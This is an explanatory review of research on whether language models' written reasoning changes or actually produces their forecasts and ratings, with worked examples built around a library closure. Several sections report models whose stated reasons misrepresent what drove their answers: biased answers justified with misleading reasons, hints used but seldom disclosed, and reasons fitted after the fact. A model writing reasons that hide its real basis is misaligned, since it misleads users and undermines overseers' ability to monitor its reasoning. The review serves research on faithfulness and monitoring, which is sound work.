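Probabilities are easier to check than ratings of how good or acceptable an event is, because they can be compared with what happens. Suppose the model gives the library a 60% chance of reopening within the year when it answers immediately, and 80% after writing out its reasons. At the end of the year, the experimenter can score both forecasts against whether the library reopened.

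### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome oᵢ counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For N forecasts,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The two library forecasts score as follows.

| Outcome | Immediate forecast of 0.6 | Reasoned forecast of 0.8 | Change |
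|---|---|---|---|
| The library reopens | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| The library stays closed | 0.36 | 0.64 | +0.28 |

Raising the forecast from 60% to 80% reduces the squared error by 0.12 if the reopening happens and increases it by 0.28 if it doesn't. If the true chance of reopening is q, the expected change is −0.12q + 0.28(1 − q), or 0.28 − 0.40q, which is zero when q is 0.7. The higher forecast therefore reduces the expected error only if events of this kind happen more than 70% of the time.

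A Brier score also needs a baseline for comparison. If 20% of the events in a set happen, answering 20% every time gives a score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, without knowledge of the individual events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with a forecast that always gives the base rate, the share of events that happen. It uses 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket.

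The score combines two abilities that reasoning can affect differently. Calibration is how closely the forecasts match how often the events happen. Ranking is giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A common measure of it is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model can have a perfect AUC and very poor calibration, for example if it gives 0.9 to every event that happens and 0.8 to every event that doesn't.

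### A rationale inserted before the same question

In the most controlled comparison, *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) gave models a customer's purchase history and an offer, and asked whether the customer would accept the offer. The researchers knew what each customer had done.

In one condition, the model had to answer "yes" or "no", and the researchers measured the probability of "yes" at the first token, divided by the combined probability of the two words. In another, the model first wrote two to four sentences of reasoning. The researchers then stopped it, added the same yes-or-no request and measured the probability in the same way, so the two conditions differed only in the written reasoning. In a third condition, the model gave the likelihood as a number from 0 to 100 before any verdict.

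The table shows the AUC without and with the rationale for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and for four versions of it with extra training. The tasks covered 2,000 grocery coupons and 3,120 online vouchers in Southeast Asia, and 2,318 offers from grocery campaigns in the United States.

| Extra training | Coupons | Vouchers | US campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 → 0.613 | 0.637 → 0.612 | 0.786 → 0.747 |
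| Many customer tasks, answer only | 0.697 → 0.682 | 0.664 → 0.580 | not tested |
| Answers from invented personas | 0.626 → 0.531 | 0.664 → 0.519 | not tested |
| US campaigns, answer only | not tested | not tested | 0.808 → 0.778 |
| Many customer tasks, reasons before answers | 0.721 → 0.584 | 0.683 → 0.558 | 0.790 → 0.698 |

The rationale made the ranking worse in 10 of these 11 comparisons and in two others, one with GPT-5.5 and one on how customers responded when a shop dropped a product. Kraisingkorn and colleagues give a p-value of about 0.003 for worse rankings in 12 of the 13 comparisons. That figure assumes the comparisons are independent, but they reuse the same customers and nearly all start from the same model.

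The top row matters most for someone who wants event ratings from a general-purpose model, and its changes are small and mixed. GPT-5.5 also changed little, with an AUC of 0.824 when it gave a number first and 0.810 when it wrote prose first. But GPT-5.5 could use hidden reasoning in both conditions, so its number-first forecasts aren't really immediate scores.

Surprisingly, ranking worsened the most for the model that had learned to write reasons before answering. On the coupon task, the best predictor was how often the customer had used coupons before. The model's immediate forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.72 with that rate, compared with 0.31 for its forecasts after a rationale. Only 17% of its rationales mentioned the rate, and many gave a plausible explanation based on price instead. The rationales from the model trained on US campaigns still cited the strongest predictor, and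 that model's ranking worsened much less.

These are correlations across a few models, but a control test also suggests that the content of the rationales causes the loss. When the researchers inserted an empty or neutral block of reasoning on the voucher task, the AUC was about 0.745, compared with 0.748 without one. Part of the loss is due to chance in which rationale the model writes, since averaging over three rationales recovered 28% of it.

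The rationales also made many forecasts more extreme. On the coupon task, the model with training in reasons gave 87% of customers a probability below 0.02 or above 0.98 after its rationale, while its immediate probabilities were spread smoothly. This is a strong example of reasoning narrowing the score distribution. The extreme forecasts don't explain the poor ranking, though, because the model without extra training made extreme forecasts for 68% of customers on the US task and its AUC fell by only 0.039.

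The calibration results are different. The next table shows the coupon results for the model that learned many customer tasks by answering only. In this set, 19.9% of customers used the coupon.

| Source of the probability | AUC | Brier score | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" at the first token | 0.697 | 0.469 | 0.759 |
| "Yes" after a rationale | 0.682 | 0.219 | 0.213 |
| A number from 0 to 100 | 0.689 | 0.149 | 0.222 |

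Without a rationale, the model's "yes" probabilities were far too high. Adding a rationale lowered their average by 55 points, to near the true rate, and more than halved the Brier score, to 0.219. However, answering 19.9% for every customer would have scored better, at 0.159. Asking the model for a number without a rationale did better still.

Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from fixing a badly calibrated yes-or-no format, which asking a different question can also do. Comparing only the first two rows would overstate the effect of reasoning. But asking for a number isn't always better. The model trained on US campaigns already had well-calibrated "yes" probabilities, and asking it for a number lowered its AUC by 0.046.

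This is direct evidence about shifts, but all the events were choices by shoppers, and the largest effects came from models with specialized training.

### Prompts that ask for reasoning

Effects on accuracy are smaller for forecasts of public events. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models forecast 100 events in politics, economics, weather and other fields whose outcomes became known after the models' training data ended. The control prompt was a request for a probability in a fixed format, and most of the other prompts added an instruction to it.

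The table shows some of the results. A negative change in the Brier score means that the prompt improved on the control.

| Prompt | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | 13.4 points | – |
| Reason step by step | 43.5% | 17.2 points | −0.011 |
| Start from the base rate | 42.8% | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
| Think in frequencies of similar cases | 42.7% | 15.2 points | −0.014 |
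| Use Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 points | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | 47.0% | 17.5 points | +0.033 |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average forecast by only 1.8 points but moved forecasts 3.8 points further from 50%. The 95% interval for the resulting change in the Brier score was roughly −0.02 to 0. After correction for the number of prompts, only the two harmful prompts in the table differed significantly from the control. The published table seems to apply the correction twice, but applying it once does not change which prompts are significant. A simpler analysis also found significant improvements for the base-rate and frequency prompts, but not for step-by-step reasoning.

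The step-by-step and Bayesian prompts both moved forecasts further from 50%, but their estimated effects on accuracy went in opposite directions. Such a shift is therefore not evidence that reasoning improved the forecast.

Combining prompts didn't help much either. In a second experiment, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, asking models to start from the base rate and then reason step by step left the Brier score unchanged to three decimal places. The best combination improved it by 0.009, which wasn't statistically significant. A prompt written by expert human forecasters, which asked for odds under several conditions, made it worse by 0.023.

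The control prompt didn't forbid reasoning, and replies could be up to 2,000 tokens long. Some control forecasts may therefore have followed written reasons, which would make the effect of asking for them look smaller than it is. The models are also old.

An earlier study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a model's forecasts were consistent with each other, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with and without chain-of-thought prompting. One check was whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100%. If a model gives the library a 70% chance of reopening and a 45% chance of staying closed, at least one forecast must be wrong, and the experimenter can see this without waiting a year to learn the outcome.

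Reasoning didn't guarantee consistency. The reasoning model o1-mini failed this check, for which a total of 110% was enough to fail, on 58% of questions from forecasting sites and 52% of questions based on news articles. Consistent forecasts also aren't necessarily accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass this check, and when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

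### Recent forecasts with reasoning off and on

A more direct test found that reasoning barely changed how confident a model was. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model specially trained in forecasting. Most prompts included news articles, and the model had to name an outcome, such as the court where a hearing would take place, and give the probability that its answer was right. In one condition, it reasoned first. In the other, the researchers inserted an empty block of reasoning to make it answer at once. They collected ten replies per question in each condition.

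The model's average stated probability for each question was nearly the same whether it answered immediately or reasoned in writing first, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and no systematic shift. On two further sets of questions, the correlation was 0.87 and 0.78. The immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the main questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in the other two sets. Reasoning raised accuracy on the main set by 1.9 percentage points.

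Reasoning concentrated the model's probability on the answer that was already leading for about two-thirds of questions. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning in 4% of cases and gave the same wrong answer in 72%. Usually the right answer wasn't among the model's candidates.

Sarfati and colleagues also divided the questions into thirds by how widely the immediate probabilities were spread over the answers. With reasoning, accuracy rose from 54% to 56% where the model strongly favoured one answer, from 35% to 39% in the middle group and from 9% to 13% where the spread was widest. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps mainly in the middle group, but accuracy rose by the same four percentage points in the last group. With only about 100 questions in each group, differences of this size are uncertain.

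This evidence is slightly less direct than a comparison of two forecasts of the same event. If the model names a different court after reasoning, its two probabilities refer to different claims, so they can be equal even though its prediction has changed. The model had also learned to reason before forecasting, so answering immediately was unusual for it.

General-purpose models may depend more on reasoning when they have to gather evidence themselves. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high reasoning effort on 90 Polymarket questions. When the model searched the web and thought about the results, its forecasts were markedly worse at low effort. Its forecasts changed much less with effort when it used a method that broke the question into explicit parts. More effort can also lead to more searching, so the difference isn't purely an effect of reasoning.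 The test also had no condition with reasoning off.

The evidence that reasoning might make a model overconfident is also indirect. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting was the worst-calibrated model on 300 prediction-market questions, although it was about as accurate as the others. Its results imply a Brier score of about 0.43, worse than the 0.24 from always answering with the base rate of 40%. But the paper compared it with different models, not with GPT-5.2 at a lower setting. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that longer reasoning can raise confidence more than correctness, but it tested small models on questions designed as traps, not on forecasts.

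### Findings that match intuition and findings that don't

Reasoning may help less when the truth is surprising. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) compiled 40 published findings on the effects of policies and classified them as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. One surprising finding was that parents collected their children late more often after daycare centres began fining them for lateness. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered a question about each finding ten times with each of five prompts.

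The models chose between fixed answers and did not give probabilities. For some questions the choices were "yes" and "no", and for others they were whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same without the policy. One prompt was for the answer only, and another included an instruction to think step by step about causes and alternative explanations.

Step-by-step reasoning helped with surprising findings, but much less than with obvious ones. The results use odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 50% means odds of 1 and 80% means odds of 4. Reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 17.3 on obvious findings. On surprising findings, the multiplier was about 4.8, which is 17.3 times the interaction odds ratio of 0.278. If a model starts at 50% accuracy, reasoning would bring it to about 95% on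 an obvious finding and 83% on a surprising one.

The mix of questions may have exaggerated the difference. Thirteen of the 21 surprising findings, but none of the obvious ones, used yes-or-no questions. The models were right on 98.7% of these, so reasoning could improve their accuracy only slightly. On only the questions about direction, reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points for obvious findings and 13.8 for surprising ones. This comparison is fairer, but it is based on 13 obvious and 8 surprising findings.

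Another possible explanation is the wording of the questions, which asked what would have happened *without* the policy. To answer correctly, a model had to reverse the policy's effect. If smaller classes improved test results, for example, the right answer is "decrease". A model that answers immediately may get the effect right but fail to reverse it, which would help to explain why accuracy on obvious findings was only 68% across all prompts. Reasoning may have helped mainly by preventing this mistake.

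On surprising findings, two mistakes can cancel out. A model that wrongly predicts that fines reduce lateness, and fails to reverse the effect, will answer "decrease" for the daycare case, which is correct. Careful reasoning could correct only one of these mistakes, making the answer wrong. Part of the smaller gain may therefore come from the design of the questions rather than the strength of the models' intuitions.

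The models may also have seen the answers, because all 40 studies were prominent enough that they were probably in the training data. Reasoning could therefore have helped the models remember published results instead of predicting them. Accuracy wasn't related to how often a study had been cited, which He takes as evidence against simple recall, but this is a weak test when every study in the set is well known. A model forecasting the library's future has no published answer to remember.

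### Towards the truth or only further from 50%

Researchers can check for unjustified boldness before the outcomes are known by testing whether revisions are predictable. A forecaster who has already used all the available evidence should not be able to predict whether the next revision will be up or down. If forecasts above 50% usually rise after more thought, the forecaster should have started higher.

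He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this idea into a measure. They fitted the line

change in probability = β₀ + β₁ × earlier probability

and used β₁ as the score. Zero means that the earlier probability doesn't predict the change. A positive value means that high forecasts rise relative to low ones. With a score of 0.04, two forecasts that start 50 points apart move another 2 points apart at each step of reasoning.

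On forecasting questions, the score was positive in all 18 combinations of model and prompt that used a chain of thought, and averaged 0.037. Random error in the earlier probabilities would tend to make the score negative, so it is unlikely to explain this result. Combinations with scores further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores. When the score was 0.04, forecasts were typically worse than always answering 50%.

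A positive score isn't always a fault, however, because spreading out a model's first forecasts improves them if they were too close to the middle. The link with accuracy is only a correlation, and some of the prompts included an instruction to stick to the first view. He and colleagues used another model to estimate the probabilities from the reasoning text, and they took the first estimate from the start of the same reply, so anchoring on the first answer could account for part of the effect.

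Writing down a reason for doubt doesn't necessarily make a forecast more cautious. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to predict series of numbers that grow ever faster and may then collapse. For Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize them but still followed the trend. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. The Brier score can miss such errors because it only records whether a value passes a chosen threshold, not how far off the forecast was.

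Reasoning seems most likely to move a probability towards the truth when the model has the relevant facts but its quick answer uses them badly. For the library, the prompt might include a builder's schedule that shows the roof will be finished in October, and a quick forecast of 60% might not fully account for it. If the quick forecast already reflects the schedule, reasoning will probably leave it about the same. If there is no schedule, writing about determined councils and reliable builders can raise the forecast to 80% without any new evidence. Finding the schedule would then help more than further reasoning. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) likewise found that differences between forecasting models depended less on their knowledge than on how much research they did.

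## Whether the written reasons produce the final score

A reasoned score follows a paragraph of reasons, but those reasons may not have produced it. The doubt is greatest when the reasoned score matches the immediate one, for example when a model gives the library closure a 35 both ways, in separate conversations and with enough repeats to rule out chance.

### Three explanations of an unchanged score

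The model may have weighed the lost study space against the repaired roof as it wrote and arrived at 35, the score it would have given anyway. In that case, the reasons confirmed a sound first judgement. The model may instead have settled on 35 before it started writing and then written reasons to justify it. Or the reasons may have been irrelevant, and the model would have given 35 after almost any paragraph.

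The difference matters to anyone who uses the reasons to check the score. If the model weighs the event while writing its reasons, it could correct a bad first score. It would justify that score if it wrote the reasons to fit it, and irrelevant reasons would leave the score unchanged.

To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter has to interfere with the reasons or with the first judgement.

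| Change | Confirmation | After-the-fact justification | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the reasons or cut them short | Score stays near 35 | Score stays near 35 | Score stays near 35 |
| Alter an important fact in the reasons | Score follows the altered fact | Score changes little | Score doesn't change |
| Replace them with reasons for the opposite view | Score changes a lot | Score changes less, if the model settled it firmly | Score doesn't change |
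| Push the first judgement up or down | Reasons may correct the score | Reasons change to fit the new judgement | Reasons don't change |

Removing the reasons is the simplest test, but it can't distinguish between the explanations here because the immediate score was already 35. The test is more informative when the two scores differ. If removing the reasons lowers the score from 48 back to 35, something in the text had raised it.

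A model may also fall between these cases. It might decide early that an event is "rather bad" and then use the reasons to choose between a score of 30 and 40.

### A test on the library closure

An experimenter could run the test as follows, with reasoning mode off and 20 separate conversations for each step:

1. Collect a paragraph of reasons from a reply that ended in 35. Start the model's reply with this paragraph, unchanged, and let it add only the score. This gives the baseline.
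2. Replace the paragraph with an ellipsis, then try again with only its first sentence.
3. Restore the paragraph but alter one fact. If it mentions a van that will lend books, change this to say that there will be no replacement service.
4. Replace the paragraph with one of similar length that implies the closure is good for residents, without giving a verdict.
5. Replace it with a neutral paragraph about the history of the building, to check whether extra text alone changes the score.
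6. Start the reply with a score of 10 in half of the conversations and 70 in the other half, and let the model write the reasons. Ask someone who can't see the scores to judge how favourable the reasons are.

Suppose the average score is 35 at baseline, 36 with an ellipsis, 35 with the neutral text, 27 without the van and 58 with the favourable reasons, and the noise floor is 3 points. The reasons then clearly affect the score. If the reasons in the last step are also much more favourable after a 70 than after a 10, the model can also justify a number it has been given. Anchoring on the first answer would contribute to that result, so we couldn't infer from it what the model does when it writes the reasons first.

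One paragraph represents only one line of argument, so the experimenter should repeat the test with several paragraphs that argue differently. The test also requires a provider that lets users write the start of the model's reply. Pasting the reasons into the user's message is a poor substitute, because models can respond differently to their own earlier text than to someone else's.

An unchanged score can be correct. If the event description mentions the van, a model should ignore a false sentence saying there was no van. It is therefore better to alter facts that the description leaves open.

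*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a complementary test that changes the event instead of the reasons. If the model's written reasons give the loss of study space as the decisive factor, the experimenter adds a temporary study hall to the description and asks for a new rating, which should be higher. If it isn't, the written reasons are probably a misleading account of what determined the original rating, even if they affected it in some other way.

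### What happens when researchers remove or replace the reasons

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that in 2023 Lanham and colleagues tested earlier models by cutting their reasoning short and inserting mistakes into it. They found cases in which larger models' answers did not depend on their written reasoning. Also in 2023, Turpin and colleagues documented models that gave convincing but misleading reasons for biased answers.

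Cox and colleagues' experiment was similar to the library test, although it used yes-or-no answers. They asked five small open models four kinds of question, including whether an action such as "telling on people" is appropriate. For each model and kind of question, they took 50 replies that gave reasons followed by the correct answer. They then replaced the reasons with an ellipsis, or with a version that GPT-5 had edited lightly to imply the opposite answer.

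The table gives the range across the five models. The accuracy figures come from a separate comparison of answers with and without reasoning.

| Question | Effect of reasoning on accuracy | Answers that changed without the reasons | Answers that changed with opposite reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this action appropriate? | −1.4 to +2.6 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | −10.4 to +11.8 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
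| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | +7.4 to +11.2 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Does this conclusion follow? | −0.2 to +24.2 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

For judgements of appropriateness, the models needed their reasons in only 2% of replies. Opposite reasons also changed these judgements less often than most other answers, perhaps because the models were more confident in them, or because a light edit to a moral argument is less convincing than a false fact.

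The anachronism questions show why the removal and replacement tests can disagree. The models usually kept their answers without any reasons, but changed them more than half the time when given reasons for the opposite answer. A model's answer can therefore be determined early and still change when the written reasons support a different one. So if favourable reasons raise the library's score from 35 to 58, this doesn't prove that the model's own reasons produced the 35.

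Cox and colleagues also tested whether they could read the answer inside the model before it wrote any reasons. As a model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these at the last token before the reasoning, and calculated

direction = average activations before a final "yes" − average activations before a final "no"

They then measured how closely the activations for new questions lined up with this direction. For questions about appropriateness, this alignment predicted the final answer almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993 to 0.998. For logic questions, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

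This suggests that the models settle simple judgements of acceptability before they write. But it doesn't show whether the written reasons confirm those judgements or only justify them afterwards. One of the actions was "keeping things clean", and a careful judge's answer to that would be just as predictable.

### Reasons that leave out what mattered

Even reasons that affect a score may omit other influences on it. Cox and colleagues summarize two 2025 studies of such omissions. Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions and found that reasoning models disclosed using them less than 20% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues asked pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Models tended to favour "yes" or "no" regardless of the order, then justified the answer with facts about X and Y.

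*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a similar test for LLM judges. The experimenter keeps the texts the same and changes only a cue that should be irrelevant, such as a label. If the ranking changes, the cue influenced the decision. If the explanation also changes, for instance by using language that matches the label, the judge is justifying the cue-influenced ranking with reasons that don't mention the cue. In the library example, the cue could be the name of the newspaper that reported the closure.

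Such reasons are hard to identify by reading them. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) measured how well a small model's reasoning matched the concepts in a question and how much the reasoning affected the answer, and found only a very weak link between the two. On school science questions, the reasoning had an above-median effect 52% of the time when it matched the concepts well and 48% of the time when it matched them poorly. On arithmetic problems, the figures were 55% and 44%.

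Visible effort in the written reasoning also does not reliably show that the reasoning produced the final score. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), changes to the prompt's format, such as where the instructions appeared, flipped 17.2% to 22.9% of four reasoning models' moral verdicts. QwQ-32B was the least stable of the four, although it often wrote "but wait" and went through the alternatives again.

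### Forcing a judgement from inside the model

Researchers can test whether a model's reasons follow its judgement by changing the judgement directly. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) did this in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, using an internal direction that tracks both approval and agreement.

They first had an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, respond to statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" by choosing to support or oppose them or by rating its support for them from 0 to 9. They then applied principal component analysis to a set of the model's activations, with one point per statement, to find the direction along which the points varied most. The set contained roughly as many statements that the model supported as statements it opposed, so this direction was likely to reflect the model's stance.

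At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26% of the variation in the activations, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's choice. The support-or-oppose format and the 0–9 ratings gave similar directions, with a correlation of 0.76.

The same direction tracked agreement with facts. Lu and colleagues derived a second direction from statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'", which the model judged right or wrong. The statements' positions along the two directions correlated at 0.995, and those of words with good or bad meanings correlated at 0.964. In smaller models, the direction matched the model's own answers better than the truth, so it seems to reflect what the model accepts rather than what is correct.

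To test whether the direction affects judgements, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations:

new activations = activations + a × direction

A positive *a* pushes the model towards approval and a negative *a* towards disapproval. The push changed the model's 0–9 ratings of the statements as expected. It also changed the model's ratings of how positive news headlines were, even though the direction came only from opinions about values. This result is relevant because rating headlines is similar to rating events, but the model rated the headlines without writing reasons. The push had no significant effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana".

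Lu and colleagues then had the model write reasons before its answer. When they pushed it to agree that "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and that the statement was therefore right. In a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when pushed towards "no" and their shared classification when pushed towards "yes".

On open questions, such as whether aliens have visited Earth, the push changed both the argument and the conclusion. The conclusion moved more, with a slope of 0.79 compared to 0.47 for the argument. The push therefore probably affected the conclusion directly as well as through the reasons.

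The researchers also reversed the order for the alphabet questions, so that the model answered first and explained afterwards. The push strongly affected the answers in both orders, and writing the reasons first did not make the model less susceptible to it. The push's coefficient in a logistic regression, which models the odds of a correct answer, was 6.77 with the reasons first and 4.60 with the answer first. The test used only 30 pairs of words, so the difference between the two figures is less certain than the effect itself. All eight models, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters, gave more coherent but false arguments when the push was against the truth.

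These experiments show that reasons can follow a judgement forced by changing the model's internal state, but not that they usually do. In ordinary use, the reasons a model writes may change its position along this direction as it writes them. The eight models were also all instruction-tuned, and none was trained to reason at length before answering.

Cox and colleagues made similar additions using the directions they had found, with more mixed results. Another model classified a random sample of 200 replies that had switched to a wrong answer. It found that 47 gave false reasons that supported the answer, 40 gave true reasons that didn't support it, and 108 gave false reasons that didn't support it. So the models often failed to justify their answers. The researchers made the additions throughout the reply, including at the answer itself, which may explain some of the mismatches between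 reasons and answers.

Cox and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model. The final answer was harder to predict beforehand on three of the four kinds of question, and pushing the model had almost no effect. They suggest that such a model works out more of its answer in the written reasoning. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and one way of pushing it.

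### Reasons before and after a moral choice

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* compares the reasons models give before a choice with those they give afterwards, which doesn't require interfering with their activations. It uses MoralLens, a scheme that sorts moral reasons into 16 kinds. The models had to decide which of two groups a self-driving car should save. In one condition they reasoned step by step and then chose, and in the other they chose and then explained.

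Another model ranked the reasons in each reply by importance. Reasons about consequences, such as the number of lives saved, counted as positive, and reasons about duties, such as treating people equally, counted as negative. The second reason had half the weight of the first. A reply with a consequence ranked first and a duty ranked second would score (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.33, on a scale from −1 to +1.

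| Measure, averaged over models | Reasons first | Choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of reasons (−1 = all duties, +1 = all consequences) | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Share of choices that saved the larger group | 79.2% | 64.1% |

Reasons written before the choice leaned further towards duties than those written afterwards, which leaned towards consequences. Even the earlier reasons were almost evenly balanced between duties and consequences overall. The difference appeared in all four sets of scenarios, which varied the people's age, gender, social status and fitness.

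If models wrote the same justification before or after choosing, the two balances should be about equal. But models saved the larger group about 15 percentage points more often when they reasoned first, so some of the justifications written after choosing were for different choices. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of having already chosen.

Reasons about duties were associated with saving more people, possibly because MoralLens counts the principle that all lives have equal value as a duty, and this principle can favour the larger group. Models that cited it more often also saved the larger group more often. A label such as "duty" is therefore a poor guide to the choice. Similarly, Madur's models often named a different ethical framework while giving the same verdict.

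Across models, the reasons written before the choices also correlated more strongly with them than the reasons written afterwards. The researchers take this as a sign that the earlier reasons reflect the decision more faithfully. But if a model's choice was already determined before it wrote anything, reasons that merely justified that choice could produce the same correlation. The 15-point change in the choices is better evidence that reasoning first had an effect, although the different instruction could account for part of it.

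### What a model can work out in a single pass

A model can settle a score before it writes only if it can judge the event within its layers. *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass* (Hu and Franke, 2024) looked for signs of this on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. It used the logit lens, which takes the model's final step of turning activations into token probabilities and applies it to earlier layers. This gives a rough picture of which answer the model would favour if it stopped there. Early layers tended to favour the tempting answer, even when the model's final answer was correct.

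*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) extended the work to 18 language models and other kinds of question. One task was to name the capital of a state where another city is a tempting wrong answer, such as Illinois, whose capital is Springfield, not Chicago. On these questions, the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B favoured the wrong city in its middle layers and the capital in its later ones. The much smaller GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model tested, favoured the capital throughout.

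Models generally took more layers to settle on the correct answer when there was a tempting alternative, but the largest models settled earlier. The evidence that models switched between answers was weaker. It was clear for capitals and unusual animals, such as whales, but not for logical arguments or sentences that went against gender stereotypes.

These questions had correct answers, so it is uncertain whether ratings develop in the same way. Still, an immediate score may differed from the one the model would have given at an earlier layer. For the library closure, the most likely score might be very low in the early layers and more moderate by the last, without any written reasoning.

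Recent models can do more reasoning without writing it down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to better base models and some changes in architecture. An immediate score may therefore reflect more reasoning than it once did. An older model might have based its score mainly on the words "only library" and "close", whereas a newer one may take account of the roof and the length of the closure before it produces a number.

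A newer model may give similar scores before and after writing its reasons, such as 35 both times, because its unwritten reasoning already covered what it later writes. But the experimenter can't read that unwritten reasoning, and a model that settles more of its score internally also has more opportunity to write reasons that merely fit that score.

### Where written reasoning does change the answer

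Written reasoning changes answers when a task needs several steps. On the logic questions, it raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, the largest model in Cox and colleagues' main experiments, from 65.4% to 89.6%. Writing down intermediate results lets the model take more steps than fit into a single pass.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared easier and harder tasks in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped the reasoning at different points and made the model answer immediately. They also trained a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from the model's activations, and had another model judge from the text alone whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

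On general-knowledge questions that mostly required recall, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 replies from DeepSeek-R1, the probe began with at least 90% confidence in the final answer and never fell below that. When asked about the term "New World Order", the model went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

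On graduate-level science questions, all three methods instead began near chance and improved together as the model wrote, so the answer seems to have emerged during the reasoning. The contrast was sharp for DeepSeek-R1 and smaller for GPT-OSS.

Some steps in the text also seemed to reflect real uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1's text showed reconsideration, backtracking or a sudden realization in 2.0% of steps in replies where the probe was confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in other replies. Its reasoning on a Python question first leaned towards an answer that was correct for version 2, then took into account that the question specified version 3. The probe's prediction changed at about the same time as the text.

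Whether the written reasons produce an event rating may therefore depend on what the rating requires. A model may need little more than a general impression to answer "How good is the closure for the residents?", and the results for questions about appropriateness suggest that it can often settle such a judgement early. If the prompt gives figures, rating the same event can take several steps of calculation. Suppose the library has 900 visits a week, the van will replace 150 of them, and postponing the repair carries a 10% risk of a three-year closure without a van. The library would lose 750 × 52 = 39,000 visits over the 52 weeks of the planned closure, and an expected 0.1 × 3 × 52 × 900 = 14,040 visits if the repair were postponed.

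On these figures alone, the closure looks worse than the wait. A model might not work this out if it answered immediately, so cutting the reasons off before the second calculation would be a useful test. If the score stays the same without that calculation, the model probably didn't use it.

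## When an evaluation can rely on one quick score

Many evaluations ask a model for only an answer, without letting it write out a calculation like the one about library visits. This saves time and money, and for some purposes the results are just as good, but it is hard to know which purposes those are.

### Where quick answers are common

Researchers testing a model's values or opinions often instruct it not to explain its answers. The study of moral wrongness ratings described earlier, for instance, asked for only a number from 0 to 100. Large forced-choice studies also leave out explanations because the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of items. Mazeika and colleagues' 500 events form 124,750 pairs, or 249,500 prompts if each pair appears in both orders. Even a tenth of those prompts would produce a lot of text if the model wrote a paragraph for each.

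Automatic grading is another common case. In tests by RAND, an American research organization, a simple grader with a single rubric matched or beat nonexpert human graders in several cases, and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. It also did better than more complex automatic pipelines.

Asking for only a score also lets the experimenter get the whole score distribution from one reply, if the provider reveals token probabilities.

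However, readers can easily mistake a table of answers given without reasoning for the models' considered views. If Mazeika is right that reasoning brings the exchange rates between lives much closer to 1, the published rates describe only how the models choose when they can't reason. A forced choice also hides hesitation, because a model that must reply with A or B can't indicate that the question lacks important details.

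### Whether reasoning makes LLM judges more accurate

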